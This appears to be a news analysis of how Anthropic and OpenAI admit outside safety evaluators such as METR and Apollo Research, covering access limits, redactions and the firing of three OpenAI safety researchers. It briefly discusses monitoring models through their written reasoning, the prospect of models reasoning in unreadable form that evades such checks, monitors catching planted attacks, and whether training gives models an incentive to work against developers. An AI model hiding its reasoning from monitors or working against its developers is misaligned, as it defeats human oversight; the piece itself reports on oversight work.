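Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing the redacted text. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and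 need approval to publish.

METR's staff may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. The restriction on architecture is the most awkward, because a model's architecture can affect its safety. Developers now catch some misbehavior by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. If a new architecture let the model do more of that reasoning in numbers that people can't read, evaluators ought to know about the change, but it would also be a valuable trade secret.

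Evaluators can learn more than they publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, says that METR saw five passages missing from the public version. Readers have to trust METR's judgment about text they can't read, but that is better than having to trust the company alone.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The evaluators can't use the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR will study one large training run. Another evaluator, Transluce, has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

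Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research, a third evaluator, may not publish anything it learned by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether an employee's warning counts as evidence.

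Employees had a recent reason to be careful. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an outside evaluator. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

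OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found a more serious breach than the researchers' letter described. They didn't say what the breach was. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is confidential. Whatever the researchers did, colleagues who don't know what they may disclose will probably tell evaluators less.

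The Skunk Works also had outsiders in the building, and in similar numbers.

| | Customer's staff at the Skunk Works | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Never more than six on the U-2 and SR-71, by Johnson's account | Six | Six, for four months |
| Who chose them | The CIA and the Air Force | Anthropic agreed to admit them | OpenAI agreed to admit them |
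| Whom they inform | The customer | The public | The public |
| What the company can hide | Little that the customer asked about | Some passages, with METR free to object | Confidential evidence, and staff remarks it won't confirm |
| What they can do about bad news | Withhold money or cancel | Publish it | Publish it |

Johnson could be open with his visitors because they worked for the people who owned the secrets. The CIA was paying for the aircraft, wanted it to succeed and had no intention of telling anyone about it. AI evaluators have to inform the public, from whom the company is hiding its methods, and they depend on the company for access. METR and Redwood had expected to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation, but it took six days over three visits, and they received the fullest set of records only on the last visit. They stood by their findings but told readers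 that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators in had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

Sometimes an evaluator can report a result without giving away the design. Lindsay Anderson could tell the Air Force that Lockheed's model reflected less radar than a tiny ball bearing without revealing the aircraft's shape. METR could likewise publish the share of planted attacks that a monitoring system caught. Apollo's task at OpenAI is harder because one of the claims it has to check is that training gave the models no incentive to work against their developers. It can hardly explain its answer without describing the training.
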